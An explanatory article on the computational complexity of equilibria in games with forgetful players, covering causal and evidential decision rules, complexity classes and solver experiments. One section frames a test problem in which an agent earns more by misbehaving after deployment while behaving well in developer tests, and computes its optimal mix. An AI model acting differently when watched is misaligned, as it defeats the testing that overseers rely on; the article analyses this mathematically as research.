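Computer scientists sort problems into classes by difficulty. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most researchers believe the classes below are harder than P, but nobody has proved it.

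The results also depend on how precise the answer has to be. An exact equilibrium can involve irrational numbers, such as (√5 − 1)/2, which is the driver's 0.62 in the car chase before rounding. Most results are therefore about approximate equilibria, in which no permitted change gains a player more than a small tolerance ε, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. At fine precision, ε is a binary number in the input, so thirty more binary digits make it about a billion times smaller. At coarse precision, the computer is allowed time that grows with a power of 1/ε.

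Most of the results in this table come from the 2023 and 2024 papers by Tewolde and colleagues. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that finding the best plan is hard.

| | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Best plan or Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, fine precision | finding one: CLS-complete | finding one: PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is bounded | deciding whether a target payoff is possible: NP-complete |
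| One player, coarse precision | finding one: polynomial time | finding one: polynomial time, with the same bound | the same question: NP-complete |
| Several players, fine or coarse | finding one: PPAD-complete | deciding whether one exists: Σ₂ᵖ-complete | deciding whether one exists: Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

PLS contains problems that a computer can solve by moving from one candidate solution to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. An evidential player can search for an equilibrium in this way. She takes one information set at a time and chooses the best probabilities there while keeping the rest of her plan fixed. If she only makes changes that raise her ex ante payoff by more than ε, she makes at most 1/ε of them, because payoffs run from 0 to 1. This limit is a thousand when ε is one thousandth, but a uselessly high 2¹⁰⁰ when ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

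Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in PLS by translating a known PLS-complete problem into a game with two actions at each information set and at most two visits to each. In the known problem, one divides the points of a network into two groups and moves one point at a time to increase the total weight of the links between the groups. The bound on the number of actions matters because the player must find the best probabilities at one information set before moving on. Without that bound, no polynomial-time method exists even at coarse precision, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

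CLS contains problems that a computer can solve by moving uphill through a continuous space. A CDT equilibrium is a point that meets the first-order conditions, so a computer can look for one by following the slope. CLS lies inside PLS, and researchers believe it is smaller. Finding a CDT equilibrium is therefore probably easier than finding an EDT equilibrium, though it is probably still hard at fine precision. In games without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same, so they are equally hard to find.

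These problems don't become easier when the game has no chance events, because an absentminded player's own choices can replace a coin flip. Suppose she chooses *a* or *b* twice without being able to tell the two choices apart. Choosing *a* and then *b* leads to one game, and choosing *b* and then *a* leads to another. If her choices match, she gets nothing. If both games have positive payoffs, she does best to choose *a* with probability 1/2 each time, and is then equally likely to reach either game.

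### Several players

PPAD contains problems whose solutions are known to exist because of a fixed-point argument, such as the one that guarantees a CDT equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game without forgetting is also PPAD-complete, so by this measure forgetting does not make the causal problem harder. Lambert and colleagues' version of the argument would not have been enough to show this, because it splits the absentminded player into agents who move in a random order, and the number of possible orders grows factorially. Ten agents have 3,628,800. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this growth by applying the argument to the original player.

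Distinguishing games that have an exact EDT equilibrium from games that don't even have an approximate one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This holds even for two-player zero-sum games with one information set per player and at most four visits to each. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution quickly if it could instantly solve any problem in NP. Here, a proposed solution gives a strategy for each player, and checking it means ruling out every possible deviation.

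For exact equilibria, Tewolde and colleagues use the class ∃ℝ, which contains problems of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. One such problem is deciding whether a single forgetful player has a plan worth at least some target. For the three-exit driver, this means checking whether 6p²(1 − p) reaches the target for some *p* between 0 and 1. Hugo Gimbert and two colleagues proved in 2020 that the general problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

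The absentminded shoot-out turns this into a question about equilibrium. It has an EDT equilibrium only if λ, the shooter's payoff when she goes left twice and the goalkeeper also goes left, is at least 3. λ can be replaced with a single-player game for the shooter, with a constant added to that game's payoffs so that the target becomes 3. The combined game then has an EDT equilibrium only if the shooter can reach the target in the single-player game.

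If she has a plan for the added game worth at least 3, the combined game has an EDT equilibrium in which she goes left twice, the goalkeeper goes right, and she gets 3. He has no reason to go left, because she would then play the added game and get at least 3. If every plan for the added game is worth less than 3, then any plan she chooses gives a λ below 3, and the shoot-out has no EDT equilibrium.

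If the added game is the two-exit drive, whose best plan is worth 4/3, we can test whether the driver can reach 1.3 by adding 1.7 to each payoff. The best plan is then worth about 3.03, so an equilibrium exists. To test whether he can reach 1.4, we add 1.6 instead, which makes the best plan worth about 2.93, so no equilibrium exists. Anyone who could always tell whether a game has an exact EDT equilibrium could therefore solve every problem in ∃ℝ.

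### Software that forgets

A computer program need not forget anything, but Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons for modelling one as forgetful. Its designers may want it to forget, for example to protect privacy. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error has to judge how good the driver is, but it may not be allowed to store information about the driver. A program may also run on many machines that cannot share information, or as many copies that serve different users. Developers may test a program in a simulation that it cannot distinguish from real use. Programs for very large games such as poker can forget unimportant details of the past to represent the present more precisely.

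The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues uses some of these situations as test problems. In their simplest simulation problem, an agent gets 10 if it misbehaves once deployed and 1 if it behaves well. Before deployment, the developer tests it with probability 4/5, up to twice, and the agent gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test. If it behaves well with probability *g*, its ex ante payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

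The agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, for a payoff of about 2.43. Always misbehaving has a payoff of only 2, but it is a CDT equilibrium because behaving well on a single visit would lose the agent more than it gains. Measured from before the start, the agent would gain 1.6 by passing the first test and lose 1.8 by behaving well when deployed.

### What the computers found

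Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems, whose trees range from under a hundred points to 23 million. Some are longer versions of the simulation problem, with several test scenarios. In others, the player searches a network for hidden groups and remembers her hits but forgets her misses. The rest are random trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

They compared three kinds of method. Gurobi, a commercial program, looks for the best plan and can prove that it has found it. Gradient descent and two variants of it look for a CDT equilibrium by following the slope. Regret matching and three variants also look for a CDT equilibrium. They keep a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the current mixture, and choose actions in proportion to the positive totals. Most runs had a limit of four hours. The times for the CDT methods are medians over 12 random starting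 points:

| Problem | Points in the tree | Gurobi | Gradient descent | Regret matching⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 34,000 | 1 h 42 min | 4.9 s | 2.8 s |
| Simulation | 4 million | unfinished | 45 min | 7 min |
| Random | 42,000 | unfinished | unfinished | 6 min |
| Random | 23 million | unfinished | 3 h 37 min | 23 min |
| Hidden groups | 2.2 million | unfinished | unfinished | 3 h 13 min |

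Gurobi finished 17 of the 61 problems, gradient descent 44 and regret matching⁺ 55. AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent, finished 60, but the researchers gave it an advantage by picking the best of 27 settings for each problem.

The CDT equilibria were often good plans. Gurobi solved six of the problems in the paper's main table, and the other methods also reached the best possible payoff on all six. But these are among the smaller problems, and none is random. On random trees with 24,000, 35,000 and 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time with plans worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69. The best median payoffs from the other methods were 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65, so these equilibria fell at least 5% short of the best plan. On the largest problems nobody knows the best plan's value, so the experiments can't show how close the equilibria came.

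Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems on which the fast methods do very badly. In one, a player chooses a probability *x* and gets 10(x¹⁰ − 0.1)². She gets 0.1 at *x* = 0 and 8.1 at *x* = 1, but her payoff falls until *x* is about 0.79 and only then rises. From a random starting point, both gradient descent and regret matching therefore end up at *x* = 0 79% of the time. An evidential player would have little trouble here, because she has only one probability to vary and can compare the two endpoints.

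### Forgetful games with a quick solution

It was already known that a single player who forgets only her own actions can quickly compute her best plan, not just an equilibrium. In *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend this result to games that can be converted into games of this kind by reordering the moves.

In one example, Alice and Bob are a team, treated as a single forgetful player. A fair die shows 0, 1 or 2. Alice can tell only whether it shows 2, and Bob sees nothing. Alice and then Bob each choose heads or tails, and they win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. When the player chooses as Bob, she has forgotten what she saw of the die as Alice, as well as what she chose. But because Bob sees nothing before he chooses, he can go first without changing the probability of any ending, which is a product of the same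 factors in either order. With Bob first, the player forgets only what she chose as Bob, and a computer can quickly find her best plan. One best plan is to always choose heads, which wins two times in three.

Gimbert and colleagues give a fast test for whether reordering works. If it doesn't, they can still rewrite any game that has no absentmindedness by splitting its endings into several parts, but for some games even the smallest rewritten version is exponentially larger. They also identify another class of games whose rewritten version is small enough to solve in polynomial time.

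None of this applies to the driver, because he is absentminded. His problem is easy because he has few actions. When the total number of actions in a game is bounded, Tewolde and colleagues' method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, if an exact one exists, no matter how many times a play passes through the same information set.

### Does the causal rule suit agents with limited computing power?

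Tewolde and colleagues raise this question at the end of their 2024 paper but don't answer it. The causal rule has an advantage for a team whose members can each adjust only their own action and cannot do long calculations, because they can check a plan quickly and an equilibrium always exists.

A CDT equilibrium is easier to find partly because the causal rule accepts more plans. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, so finding a CDT equilibrium can't be harder than finding an EDT one. But a plan that is easy to find isn't necessarily a good one. On the three-exit road, a driver can come up with the plan of always exiting without a computer, but it earns him nothing.

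An agent with limited computing power can also use the causal sums to find a plan quickly, then use any remaining time to compare its ex ante payoff with those of a few very different plans. In the simulation problem, for example, an agent that always misbehaves gets a payoff of 2. A single calculation shows that behaving well half the time on every visit is worth 2.42, almost as much as the best plan. This comparison is an evidential test, but it doesn't require finding the maximum of a polynomial.

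With several players, the largest difference in difficulty comes from deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists. But a player can often choose well without knowing this. For example, the absentminded shooter can choose well if she knows how likely the goalkeeper is to go left.
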